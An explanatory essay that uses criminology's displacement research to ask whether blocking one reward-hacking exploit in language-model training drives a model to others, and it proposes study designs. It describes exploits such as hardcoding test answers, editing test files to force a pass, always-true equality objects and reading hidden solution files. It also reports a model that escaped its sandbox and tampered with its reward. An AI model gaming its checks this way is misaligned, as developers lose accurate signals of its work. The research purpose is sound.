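# Does blocking one reward hack push a model into other exploits?

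## Reward hacking and the question of displacement

Reward hacking, also known as specification gaming, is when a system gets a high reward without doing what its designers intended. Developers of language models run into it often, and they usually treat it one case at a time, by finding the exploit and no longer rewarding it. It is less clear whether the model then does the task properly or settles on another exploit.

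Suppose developers are training a small language model to code, and one task is to write a function that solves sudoku puzzles. The working folder contains a description of the task, an empty solution file and a test file with five puzzles and their answers. The model earns a reward of 1 if its function passes all five tests and 0 otherwise. The model writes a function that recognises the five puzzles and returns their stored answers. It earns a reward of 1, but the function cannot solve any other puzzle.

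The developers notice and rewrite the test file so that it draws new puzzles on every run and checks each returned grid against the rules of sudoku. The stored answers no longer pass. As training continues, the model may edit the test file, which it still has permission to change, so that the file reports a pass whatever the function returns. It may instead learn to write a working solver, or it may submit a solver that fails on the harder puzzles, say so in its report and receive no reward.

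For *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) built a workspace much like this one for 154 hard programming problems. The model gets a problem statement, a solution template, a file of test cases and a script that runs them, and it can read, change or run all four. Gabor and colleagues count hardcoded answers and almost any tampering with the tests as reward hacking. Partial solutions are a grey area. For example, a program might solve small inputs by brute force and return 0 for every large input, because 0 is usually right. They class such programs as misbehaviour but not as reward hacking, since a stuck programmer might offer the same thing as a best effort.

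A single coding task can offer many exploits, or ways of gaming the reward. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so no program that follows the specification can pass. Some models returned an object whose equality check is always true, which makes it match any expected answer. Others wrote a function that counted its own calls and changed its output accordingly.

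### How training strengthens an exploit

The developers in the example train the model with reinforcement learning. The model receives a prompt and produces several outputs, and a grader scores each one. The training algorithm then updates the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats with new prompts, often for hundreds of steps or more. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because they treat it as a rule for choosing outputs, one that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt.

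The update depends on the outputs and their scores, not directly on what the developers meant. If the function with the five stored answers scores 1, the update makes the model more likely to write such functions, just as it would for real solvers if one of those had scored 1.

The grader can be a program or another model. A verifier is usually a program, such as a test suite or a checker that compares a mathematical answer with the known one. A judge is a language model that grades the output, often against written criteria. To train a reward model, developers have people, or AI systems standing in for people, compare pairs of answers. The model learns to predict how good these raters would find a new answer, and that prediction serves as the reward.

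All of these graders can make mistakes, and an exploit depends on the grader accepting an output it should have rejected. A test suite with few cases accepts programs that work only on those cases. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a similar weakness in a judge that graded web pages from their source code and screenshots. The models in training learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that the weak points of reward models tend to be surface features that the human raters happened to like, such as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting.

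Many of the experiments on language models use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt, and the grader scores each one. GRPO then calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as how much better an action is than the average one. The advantage determines the direction and strength of the update.

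Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a hard prompt and only one, a hardcoded function, passes. The average score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the hardcoded function gets an advantage of about 2.6. On an easier prompt where six of the eight answers pass, the same function would get about 0.6, because most of the other answers scored as well as it did. More generally, *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) notes that on hard prompts an accepted exploit is often the only rewarded answer in its group, and so receives a large advantage. When all eight answers get the same score, the advantages are all zero and, as *RePO* (2025) notes, the learning signal fades.

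Once the developers rewrite the sudoku tests, the hardcoded functions score 0. If every answer in the group is hardcoded, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from that prompt until an answer passes. The first answer to pass may contain a real solver or an edited test file, and the update will strongly reinforce whichever it is.

### The gap between the reward and the intent

Developers cannot write down everything they want from a program or an essay, so they train on a stand-in that they can compute. Wang and colleagues use *r\**(*x*, *y*) for the true value to the developers of output *y* given prompt *x*, and *r̃*(*x*, *y*) for the reward that training uses. The difference *r\** − *r̃* is the proxy gap. On their account, reward hacking occurs when training shifts probability towards outputs that raise *r̃* while lowering *r\**.

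Read literally, that definition might not cover the sudoku model. The model could not solve sudoku before or after training, so nothing of true value was lost. The broader sense, which counts any unintended route to the reward, does cover it and is more useful for counting exploits before and after a fix.

Counting exploits also requires some measure other than the reward, because a successful exploit and a correct solution get the same reward. Researchers use a gold score, a better measure of true quality that they use to check training but never to guide it. The term comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then trained the policy against a small one while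 tracking the large model's score. At first both scores rose. With more training, the large model's score fell while the small model's score kept rising. In coding, hidden tests that developers run only after training can serve as the gold score if the tests are good.

One repair can be enough to make a reward unhackable, as an example in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows. The paper, which gave the first formal treatment of reward hacking, describes a household robot whose owner wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen clean and values each room at 1. If the reward covers only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner values those outcomes at 1 and 2. The paper calls a reward hackable when it ranks two policies in the wrong order like this. If the reward also covers the bedroom,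 the kitchen still counts for nothing, but no set of rooms earns more than another while being worth less to the owner.

The robot, however, has only eight policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues also consider all policies that pick actions with some probability, which is closer to how a language model works. For these policies, they prove that a reward is safe from hacking only if it is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. So if a repaired reward is still informative but imperfect, there is at least one pair of policies in which the worse one scores higher. The proof does not show whether training will ever reach the worse policy, so that has to be tested by experiment.

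### What can follow a block

A block is any intervention aimed at a known exploit. Many blocks repair the task. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes graders for programming tasks that generate fresh inputs at grading time, so stored answers fail, much as they did on the new sudoku tests. During the work behind *Maco-RL* (2026), models copied finished fixes from the project's version history, so the developers removed that history and other copies of the solution. A block can also be a penalty. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that inspects submissions that passed the tests. Those it classifies as hacks receive zero reward. Developers can also retrain a reward model that overvalues long answers, or add an instruction to the prompt.

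Checking that a block works on its target is fairly easy. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) sets out a sensible criterion for a new test: the correct solution must pass it and the exploit must fail it. But a test can meet this criterion for one exploit and still leave the policy free to earn the same reward some other way as training continues.

Blocking one exploit can raise, lower or leave unchanged the rate of the others. Suppose the sudoku model hardcodes answers in 40 of every 100 attempts and edits the test file in 10, and the block brings hardcoding down to zero. If the block causes edits to rise to, say, 30, that is displacement. If edits stay at 10, the block has had no effect beyond its target. If the block causes edits to fall to, say, 3, criminologists would call that a diffusion of benefits. Determining which of these happened requires a comparison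 with training that continued without the block, since edits might have risen or fallen anyway.

A block can still be useful if it causes some displacement. With 30 edits, total gaming still falls from 50 attempts to 30, and the total would be unchanged only if there were 50 edits. But some exploits are more harmful than others. A hardcoded function spoils one solution, while an edited test file can hide faults in everything the file checks, so a smaller number of edits may do more harm than the hardcoding they replace.

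Fixing exploits one by one takes considerable effort, and whether it is worthwhile depends on what happens to the others. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives some idea of the effort involved. In February 2026 the company, which develops the Claude models, discarded three days of training after it saw signs of reward hacking. One sign was that the model kept gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. By spring Anthropic was producing training environments (tasks together with their tools and graders) faster than it could vet them, and a person had to rule on each one that the automated review flagged. In April it froze changes to its environments for about a month. It flagged more than a tenth of those in use, for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and put them back only after repair.

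If displacement is complete, blocking one exploit only replaces it with another, possibly one that reviewers find harder to spot, and developers would do better to change the training method or the incentives as a whole. If a block affects only its target, it makes sense to start with the most common exploit. If blocking one exploit also reduces others, an effect called diffusion, a few well-chosen fixes could prevent as much gaming as many separate ones. The total amount of gaming also matters because it may teach models other harmful behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that were open to hacking, and in simulations the model later broke out of its sandbox and tampered with its own reward function. If gaming in general teaches such behaviour, removing one exploit helps only to the extent that it reduces the total.

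Opinion in the field leans towards displacement. Rogero (2026) writes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that "when one avenue for cheating is closed, AI agents often escalate." The review describes agents that look for leaked answers on the web, then in a test's source code, then on third-party sites, and in one case resort to cyberattacks. But this sequence combines incidents with different models on different tests. For one incident, in which the Qwen Team blocked certain GitHub actions, the review reproduces a graph of training with and without a block, but the graph compares scores on a coding benchmark, not how often the agents turned to other exploits. The sequence therefore suggests that displacement can happen, but not how large the effect is. *The Verification Horizon* states the pessimistic view more generally, describing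 reward hacking as "not a bug that can be patched" but a consequence of sustained training on an imperfect objective. Its developers still patch exploits and add newly found ones to their list as training proceeds.

A direct experiment would offer a policy several exploits, remove some, and observe how it uses the rest. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a plan for a similar experiment, with 26 kinds of exploit that range from inserting a particular comment to altering the inputs from which a test computes its expected answers. The plan includes studying how far removing only the easy opportunities prevents reward hacking from emerging.

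Criminologists have spent decades measuring whether preventing burglary or theft in one place moves it to another or reduces crime nearby too. Their methods can be applied to reward hacking without assuming that models have criminal motives. As Ozer and Nti (2026) point out in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, a model can select the same shortcut a person would simply because it serves the objective.

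## How displacement and diffusion are defined and measured

In criminology, displacement means that an offender who cannot commit one crime commits another instead. Thomas Reppetto listed five forms in 1976. The offender can move to another place, wait for another time, choose another target, change tactics or turn to another type of offence. Barnes, in *Defining and Optimizing Displacement* (1995), credits Barr and Pease with adding a sixth in 1990, in which new offenders replace those who have stopped or gone to prison. Most of the six have a counterpart in the sudoku task.

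| What changes | In crime | In reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A burglar moves to another neighbourhood | The policy hardcodes answers in other tasks, whose tests the developers have not repaired |
| Time | A burglar works by day instead of at night | A counterpart exists only if the block operates part of the time and the prompt reveals when |
| Target | A thief steals older cars because new ones have steering locks | The policy hardcodes the answers to a second test in the same task, such as a speed test |
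| Tactic | A burglar breaks in at the front because a gate closes off the back alley | The policy edits the test file instead of hardcoding answers |
| Type of offence | A burglar turns to robbery | The policy stops gaming the tests and flatters the judge that grades its written report |
| Offender | A new dealer takes over a street after an arrest | None within a training run, which has a single policy |

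Developers who worry that a block will push a model into other exploits usually mean a change of tactic, in which the task and the reward stay the same and the model finds another way to get the reward. A new tactic is harder to distinguish from a new type of offence in reward hacking than in crime. A burglar who turns to cheque fraud needs different skills and gets a different kind of gain, whereas every exploit earns the model reward. The distinction is useful mainly when the reward has several parts, such as a test result and a judge's score, because the model can then switch from gaming one part to gaming another.

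The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement*, part of a guide for police, uses "displacement" only for changes offenders make so they can keep offending. It calls the arrival of new offenders "replacement." Something like replacement can happen between training runs. If developers discard a policy that hardcodes answers and train a new one on the same faulty tests, the new policy may learn to hardcode too.

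Hesseling points out in *Displacement* (1994) that the forms of displacement can combine, as when a burglar moves to a new neighbourhood, uses new tactics and works at a different hour. A policy could likewise start editing test files in tasks where it had never hardcoded anything. A study that looked for edits only in the sudoku task would miss this.

Researchers can also disagree about whether the same behaviour counts as displacement, and Barnes describes four choices that lead them to do so. They may study one offender's reasons or the total amount of crime. They may include only offenders whom the measure stopped, or also those who heard about it. They may or may not require the new crime to replace a particular failed attempt. They may allow a day or many years for the new crime to happen. One study of burglars counted a replacement crime only if it came on the same day.

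Measuring total exploits is the practical choice for a model in training, because no one can tell which edited test file replaced which hardcoded function. It also doesn't require knowing why the policy changed its behavior.

### Diffusion of benefits

In *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994), Clarke and Weisburd argue that worry about displacement had led criminologists to overlook the opposite effect. They define diffusion of benefits as the spread of a measure's benefits beyond the places, people, crimes or times it targets. They propose two causes, deterrence and discouragement.

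Deterrence works when offenders overestimate their risk of arrest. In the north of England, a bus company fitted live cameras to two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras to three more. Vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet, apparently because children did not know which buses had cameras. Discouragement works when offenders expect more effort or less reward. On one British housing estate, burglars had often broken in to empty coin-fed gas and electricity meters. The authorities removed the meters only from homes that had already been burgled, but the risk of burglary fell across the estate because burglars could no longer count on finding a meter full of cash.

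A policy can show patterns that resemble deterrence and discouragement, even though it doesn't fear arrest. If a judge penalizes hardcoding, the update that makes hardcoding less likely may also make edits to the test file less likely, because the two behaviours depend partly on the same weights. This would look like deterrence. Discouragement could arise if two exploits share a first step. For example, the policy might open the test file, then usually copy the answers but occasionally edit the file. Once the answers are useless, opening the file rarely leads to reward, so training may make the policy open it less often, which would also reduce the edits.

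Clarke and Weisburd do not count every fall in crime beyond a measure's target as diffusion. When the authorities closed down a red-light area in North London, burglary and car theft also fell, probably because the people responsible no longer had a reason to come. Clarke and Weisburd call this a side effect because the causal link is direct and unsurprising. Blocks on exploits need the same distinction. If developers make every file except the solution read-only, the policy can no longer edit the test file, delete it or replace the script that runs it. All three exploits count as targets of that block, even if the developers were thinking only of edits. Their disappearance shows that the file permissions work, but not how training has changed the policy's other behaviour.

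### Counting harm as well as frequency

Barr and Pease distinguished benign from malign displacement. Displacement is benign if the new crimes do less harm than the old ones would have done, for example when robbers turn to petty theft. It can also be benign if the same amount of crime spreads more evenly over a population instead of falling on a few repeat victims. Displacement is malign if it makes matters worse, through more crimes, more serious crimes or more vulnerable victims.

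A shift from editing test files to hardcoding would usually be benign, and a shift in the other direction would usually be malign. In the earlier example, a block cuts hardcoding from 40 attempts in every 100 to zero, while edits to the test file rise from 10 to 30. If the developers judge one edit to be three times as harmful as one hardcoded function, the weighted harm rises from 70 to 90, even though the number of hacked attempts falls. If they judged an edit to be only twice as harmful, the weighted harm would be the same before and after the block.

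Such weights are a matter of judgment, so a study should not report only a weighted total. In *Amending the WDD test to incorporate harm weights*, Wheeler (2020) estimates a measure's effect on each type of crime separately, multiplies each estimate by its harm weight, and adds up the results, with a confidence interval for the total. If a study of exploits also reports the separate estimates, readers who disagree with the weights can substitute their own.

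### The weighted displacement quotient

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, developed the weighted displacement quotient to measure how far burglary moves when a prevention scheme begins. It uses crime counts from three areas. Area A receives the scheme. Area B is a buffer, usually next to A, where displaced crime is most likely to go. Area C is a control that shows the general trend. With 0 marking the period before the scheme and 1 the period after it begins, the quotient is:

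(B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

Suppose the police add patrols in area A, and burglaries there fall from 200 to 80. Burglaries rise from 100 to 104 in buffer area B and fall from 1,000 to 800 in the control area. Divided by the control area's count, burglaries go from 0.20 to 0.10 in A, a change of −0.10, and from 0.10 to 0.13 in B, a change of +0.03. The quotient is B's change divided by A's, 0.03 / −0.10, or −0.3.

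The buffer's increase of only four burglaries understates the displacement, because burglary fell by a fifth in the control area. The same trend would have brought the buffer down to 80 burglaries, so it had 24 more than expected. Area A would have fallen to 160 without the patrols, so it had 80 fewer than expected. The extra burglaries in the buffer therefore offset 30% (24/80) of the reduction in A.

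When crime in A falls relative to the control, the denominator is negative. A relative rise in the buffer makes the quotient negative, which indicates displacement, and a relative fall makes it positive, which indicates diffusion. If burglaries in the buffer had dropped to 64, for instance, the quotient would have been +0.2. At −1, displacement cancels the whole gain, and below −1 the scheme has done more harm than good. Above +1, the buffer has benefited more than the target area.

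The quotient's sign is misleading if the scheme fails. If crime rises in both A and B relative to the control, the numerator and denominator are both positive, so the quotient is positive even though no benefit has spread. Ratcliffe and Breen, in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement* (2011), avoid this problem by reporting the numerator, which they call the buffer displacement measure, separately from the denominator, which they call the success measure.

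The quotient also doesn't show the size of the effect, since −0.3 could describe 80 prevented burglaries or eight. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* adds a total net effect, which counts the crimes prevented in both areas after allowing for the trend. In the example it is 80 − 24, or 56 burglaries. According to the Center, analysts can use the formulas for any form of displacement, not just movement between places. The places, tactics or offences they check for displacement must be logically connected to the target, proportionate in size and free from other influences.

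### From areas to training runs

When the quotient is applied to reward hacking, the targeted exploit can stand in for area A and the other exploits for area B. Criminologists have to use a separate area that resembles the target as their control, and Bowers and Johnson caution that the results depend on which area they choose. Developers can get a much better control by running the same training twice, from the same saved copy of the model and with the same tasks, settings and number of steps, and applying the block in only one run.

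The unblocked run shows directly how common each exploit would have been without the block, so the measure doesn't need to divide by a third quantity. The displacement share is the increase in other exploits from the unblocked run to the blocked run, divided by the decrease in the targeted exploit. Suppose the final rates, as percentages of all attempts, are as follows.

| | Control run | Blocked run | Difference in points |
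|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted exploit | 30% | 2% | −28 |
| Other exploits | 5% | 12% | +7 |
| All exploits | 35% | 14% | −21 |

The displacement share is 7 divided by 28, or 25%, and total hacking fell by 21 points. The share has the opposite sign to the criminologists' quotient, which would be −0.25 here. A negative share indicates diffusion. A share of 100% means total hacking is unchanged, and anything higher means the block increased total hacking.

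Comparing the blocked run with its own earlier results would give a different answer. Suppose the targeted exploit stood at 20% and the others at 2% when the block began. The targeted exploit then fell by 18 points while the others rose by 10, so the displacement share would appear to be 56%. But both kinds of exploit were still spreading, as the control run shows, and the others would have reached 5% without the block.

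The control must also be unaffected by the block. Clarke and Weisburd describe cameras installed at some London Underground stations, after which thefts and robberies also fell at nearby stations without cameras. The evaluators took the drop at the nearby stations for a coincidence, but it may have been diffusion. If they had used those stations as a control, the cameras would have seemed to do little. Developers would risk the same error if they repaired half the tasks in a single training run and used the other half as the control. Both halves train the same weights, so whatever the policy learns on the repaired tasks can change its behaviour on the rest.

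### What a study needs

Researchers should list the exploits and define each one before they see the results. Otherwise they may classify any exploit that happened to increase as displacement. The definitions should cover attempts that use two exploits at once, such as hardcoding the answers and editing the test file. If such an attempt is counted once for each exploit, the rates will add up to more than the share of attempts that involved hacking.

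The list of exploits a study tracks can be too short or too long. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* similarly warns that a small buffer area may miss displaced crime, while the ordinary volume of crime in a large one may hide it. Clarke and Weisburd quote Ken Pease's warning that if burglars scattered into robbery, cheque fraud and drug dealing, even total displacement would be undetectable. A policy's hacking could likewise scatter over a dozen rare exploits, each rising by less than the noise. A study should therefore test the combined rate of all untargeted exploits as well as each rate separately.

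The detector that counts exploits should be independent of the block. Suppose a judge penalizes hardcoded answers during training and researchers use the same judge to measure the outcome. The policy may learn to disguise the answers, for instance by computing them from a long formula. The judge then finds almost no hardcoding, and the researchers conclude that the block worked. A second detector that works differently, such as a program that runs each function on new inputs, can catch the disguised answers.

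A gold score can reveal exploits missing from the list. In the example above, suppose that every listed exploit earns reward and fails the hidden tests. In the control run, the grader accepts 60% of attempts and the hidden tests accept 25%. The 35-point gap equals the rate of the listed exploits. In the blocked run, the grader accepts 50% and the hidden tests accept 30%, but the listed exploits account for only 14 points of the 20-point gap. The other 6 points could come from an unanticipated exploit or from honest programs with bugs that the grader missed, so someone has to read a sample of those attempts. If they are all exploits, the displacement share is 46% instead of 25%, and total hacking fell by 15 points instead of 21.

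Each condition needs several training runs with different random seeds. The seed determines which outputs the policy tries, so one run may find a rare exploit that another misses. An average exploit rate of 12% over five runs could mean that every run was close to 12%, or that one reached 60% and the other four stayed at zero. Thousands of attempts from one run cannot distinguish these cases, because they all come from a policy with the same training history. The uncertainty in the result should therefore reflect the variation between runs.

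Training must also continue long enough after the block for displacement to appear. A policy that has lost its main source of reward may take hundreds of steps to find another, so a study that stops after 20 steps could miss the change. Measurements at several points can show whether displacement is still growing when the study ends, or whether an early benefit is fading.

Finally, studies should report how often each exploit occurs as well as its share of all hacking, because that share can rise even if the exploit becomes no more common. In the example, other exploits make up 14% of hacked attempts in the control run and 86% in the blocked run. If they had stayed at 5% of all attempts, their share of hacking would still have risen to 71%, because the targeted exploit had nearly disappeared. Readers also need these rates to recognise when the displacement share is misleading. If a block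 lowers the targeted exploit by only one percentage point, a chance rise of one point in other exploits produces a displacement share of 100%.

### Fixed-policy and retraining tests

In a fixed-policy test, researchers block an exploit and observe the model without training it further. They might take the sudoku model, make the test file read-only and collect 500 attempts. Such tests take little compute and can reveal some displacement. A model that works in several steps may try to edit the test file, receive an error message and then hardcode the answers in the same attempt. Another exploit may also become more common because the model was already inclined to use it whenever its usual one was unavailable.

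In a retraining test, researchers continue training under the block or restart it from the beginning. Only this kind of test can show optimization finding something new. If a policy produces an exploit once in 10,000 attempts, a fixed-policy test with 500 attempts has about a 95% chance of never seeing it. A training run that collects 1,024 attempts per step would produce it about ten times in 100 steps, even at a constant rate. The rate would probably rise, because training reinforces each success. In a fixed-policy test, the weights stay the same, so one success doesn't affect later attempts.

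Retraining can continue from a policy that already hacks or start again from the original model. The first method shows what happens when developers repair a task partway through a run. The policy may carry over habits, such as opening the test file first, that help it find a second exploit. Starting again shows whether the repaired task leads to hacking in a model without those habits. Each method needs its own control, with the same starting point and the same amount of training but no block.

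### Environments with planted exploits

Exploits are easier to count when researchers plant them. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) built 21 text games in which a model can also use a simulated file system, and planted exploits in the files. Every action passes through a layer of software between the model and the game. This layer flags hacks by fixed rules, so no human or AI judge has to interpret what the model did.

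Thirteen single-player games have a hidden file that contains the solution, and the software flags any attempt to read it. Five of them also have a bug in their source code, which the model can inspect. In sudoku, the bug lets a player fill cells with zeros, which the game ignores when it checks for a win. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, the bug lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one. In the eight two-player games, the model can read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees.

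Roth and colleagues measured a hack rate, the share of trajectories that contain at least one hack. A trajectory is a series of one or more games in which the model keeps its memory. Across 12 models, the average hack rate was 34.8% for exploiting bugs, 17.5% for reading the opponent's instructions, 12.7% for opening solution files and 3.8% for inserting text. A model's rate on one exploit poorly predicted its rate on another. GPT-5.4 never opened a solution file but exploited bugs in 28% of trajectories, while GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% and inserted text in 5.7%. A study that tracked only one exploit could therefore miss most of a model's hacking.

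They also found that most models hacked more as the games became harder, for example with fewer guesses allowed in the word game Wordle. The blocked and control runs in a displacement study should therefore use tasks of equal difficulty. When a model played ten Wordle games in a row and hacked once, it almost always hacked again. Ten such games provide much less evidence than ten separate trials, which is a good reason to count trajectories.

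The measures would need some changes to track displacement. The hack rate counts a trajectory once, whichever exploit the model used. It would not change if a model switched from the solution file to the bug, so each exploit needs its own rate. Roth and colleagues also report how often models win the games in which they do not hack. A block can change which games are in this group, so the win rate is not a safe gold score for comparing runs. If models hack mostly in hard games, a block that stops the hacking adds hard games to the group and may lower the win rate even though the models play as well as before.

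The fixed rules make detection consistent, but they cannot establish intent. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model might open a file out of curiosity, or trigger a bug by mistake. The rules also cover only the planted exploits, so an accidental flaw in one of the games would go unnoticed.

All of these results come from fixed-policy tests that blocked none of the planted exploits, and Roth and colleagues leave training in their environments to future work. The five games with both a solution file and a bug would suit a retraining test. Researchers could train a model until it regularly opened the solution file, remove the file in half of the runs and continue training in all of them. The software would then record whether the model used the bug more often in the runs without the file.

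## What the record on crime shows

Critics of crime prevention have often assumed that displacement is inevitable. Hesseling traces this view to three premises: offenders want to commit a fixed amount of crime, they can switch easily between crimes, and they never run out of targets. The evidence supports these premises only in part. Displacement happens, but it usually offsets only some of the crime a measure prevents, and sometimes crimes the measure didn't target fall too. Most of this evidence is about whether crime moves to nearby streets. Much less is about whether offenders change tactics, the form of displacement closest to a model switching exploits.

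### Reviews of the evidence

Hesseling collected 55 studies, published up to 1993, in which researchers had looked for displacement. Twenty-two found none, and six of these found diffusion of benefits. The other 33 found some displacement. None reported that it was complete, but few of the studies measured how much crime had moved. In two studies, one of steering locks on cars in England and one of 100 extra police officers in a New York precinct, the researchers concluded that displacement had offset the gain. Many of the designs were also weak. Fifteen studies took measurements only once, after the intervention began, and Hesseling lists only three that used a separate control group with measurements before and after.

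*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which changes the setting of a crime, for example with locks, lighting or cameras, instead of trying to reform offenders. Many evaluations checked for more than one form of displacement or in several places, so the review covered 574 observations. It found displacement in 26% of them and diffusion in 27%. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down 572 of these observations.

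| What might change | Times examined | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Tactic | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |

Overall, researchers found displacement and diffusion about equally often, but only because diffusion between places was so common. They found displacement more often than diffusion for each of the other four forms, and in 28% of observations versus 17% across those four combined. They may have checked for changes of time or target mainly where they already suspected them, which would inflate the rates. Still, the findings on place are a poor guide to what happens with tactics.

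The percentages also don't measure the size of each effect. Crime counts go up and down by chance, so even if no measure had any effect outside its target area, researchers would see some increases nearby and about as many decreases. Thirteen of the studies provide better evidence because they had enough data to calculate a net effect using the weighted displacement quotient. When crime moved to nearby areas in these studies, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction in the target area, so the measures still tended to reduce crime overall.

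Later reviews used meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies into an average effect and gives more weight to the more precise ones. In 2011, Bowers and colleagues combined the 16 evaluations with suitable data on police operations focused on particular places, such as crackdowns and extra patrols. For each evaluation, they calculated one odds ratio for the target area and another for the area around it. If crime in the surrounding area falls from 100 to 80 while crime in a control area stays at 500, the odds ratio is 100/80 divided by 500/500, or 1.25. A ratio above 1 means that crime fell relative to the control area.

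Bowers and colleagues found that diffusion was at least as likely as displacement. Diffusion was most likely where the operation had clearly reduced crime in the target area, and where the police had tackled the conditions behind a recurring problem. It was also more likely in randomized trials, which suggests that weak study designs don't explain why displacement seems limited.

Telep, Weisburd and colleagues (2014), in *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, reviewed measures that covered larger areas. They found 43 studies, none of them randomized, and could include 20 in a meta-analysis. Crime fell significantly in the target areas, with no significant displacement or diffusion overall. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades such reviews, has low confidence in this one. A large British programme for deprived neighbourhoods had similar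 results. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, crime showed signs of moving into only 2% of the 383 buffer zones around the neighbourhoods, while 23% showed diffusion and the rest showed neither.

Hot-spot policing concentrates officers on the few corners, blocks or addresses where much of a city's crime happens. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) covers 65 studies containing 78 tests of the practice. In 62 of the tests, crime or disorder fell noticeably at the hot spots. In only 46 did researchers check whether crime moved to nearby areas (displacement) or fell there too (diffusion), and on average they found diffusion. A reanalysis, *Does hot spots policing have meaningful impacts on crime* (2026), estimates an average reduction of 16% at the hot spots. Several of the meta-analyses include the same studies,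 so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem.

CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, reviewed studies published up to March 2021 and concluded that diffusion is more likely than displacement. Of the studies that measured each effect, 30 of 33 found diffusion and 38 of 69 found displacement. These rates may not be comparable, since researchers may be more inclined to report on diffusion when they have already noticed a fall in crime nearby.

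### Jersey City and Bogotá

Most evaluations are designed to test whether a measure works in its target area, and check for displacement only as a secondary question. Displacement was the main question in an experiment in Jersey City, New Jersey. Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues reported it in a 2006 journal article, *Does crime just move around the corner*, and again in *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (2010).

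Weisburd and colleagues chose one small area with street prostitution and another with drug dealing and violent crime. Around each they marked out two catchment areas, one right next to the target and one slightly farther away. The catchment areas needed enough crime for a decrease to show, but not so much that it would hide an increase. The researchers also preferred crimes that bring in money, because offenders who need an income have a strong reason to carry on elsewhere. They planned to include a burglary site too, but dropped it because the police did not carry out the measures consistently.

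In the drug area, the police replaced two officers with a task force of nine. In the prostitution area, they arrested prostitutes and clients, fenced off a wooded area and worked with groups that offered drug treatment and other help. Officers needed a specific justification for any arrest in the catchment areas. Trained observers made more than 6,000 visits of 20 minutes each to individual blocks before, during and after the operation and recorded what they saw.

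In the first month, observed prostitution in the target area fell by almost 70%, from about three incidents per visit to one. Adjusted for citywide trends, it also fell by 63% in the nearer catchment area and 55% in the farther one. Drug activity fell by 55% in its target area and by 33% to 80% in the surrounding areas, depending on the area and period. The decreases in the surrounding areas were not statistically significant at the 5% level because there was so little drug activity there initially.

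Weisburd and colleagues also interviewed 98 people the police had arrested in the two target areas. Only three prostitutes and six drug offenders said they had moved their business. Most offenders lived close to where they worked and felt comfortable there, and drug dealers feared violence if they tried to sell on someone else's turf.

Some offenders did adapt in ways the observers could not see. Some prostitutes began to arrange meetings with clients in advance instead of waiting on the street. The observers counted only what happened in public, so they would have recorded this as a fall in prostitution. Weisburd and colleagues reasonably argue that the neighbourhood still benefits when the trade moves indoors, but the study does not show how much of it continued there.

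The decreases in the catchment areas could also have more than one cause. Offenders did not know where the operation ended, so they may have been wary of the nearby blocks as well. The police had also taken some offenders off the streets for long periods, and those people had probably been active in the catchment areas too. Their absence would reduce crime there regardless of how the remaining offenders responded. With only two sites and no comparison sites, the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

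A much larger trial in Bogotá, Colombia, had a less encouraging result. In 2016, the city randomly assigned 1,919 street segments (stretches of road between two intersections) to extra police patrols, better municipal services such as lighting and clean-up, both, or neither. *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) reports that 756 segments received extra patrols for eight months. Police time on these segments rose from about 92 minutes a day to 169.

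So many streets were treated that most control streets in the dense city centre were close to one. If crime had moved onto the control streets, a simple comparison would have overstated the patrols' effect. Blattman and colleagues therefore grouped the untreated streets by their distance from treated streets. Crime within 250 metres of a treated street differed from crime farther away, but crime at 250 to 500 metres did not differ from crime beyond 500 metres. They used the streets within 250 metres to measure spillovers and the farther ones as controls. To check how easily chance could produce their estimates, they simulated thousands of other random assignments of the same streets and calculated the estimates each would have produced if the measures had no effect.

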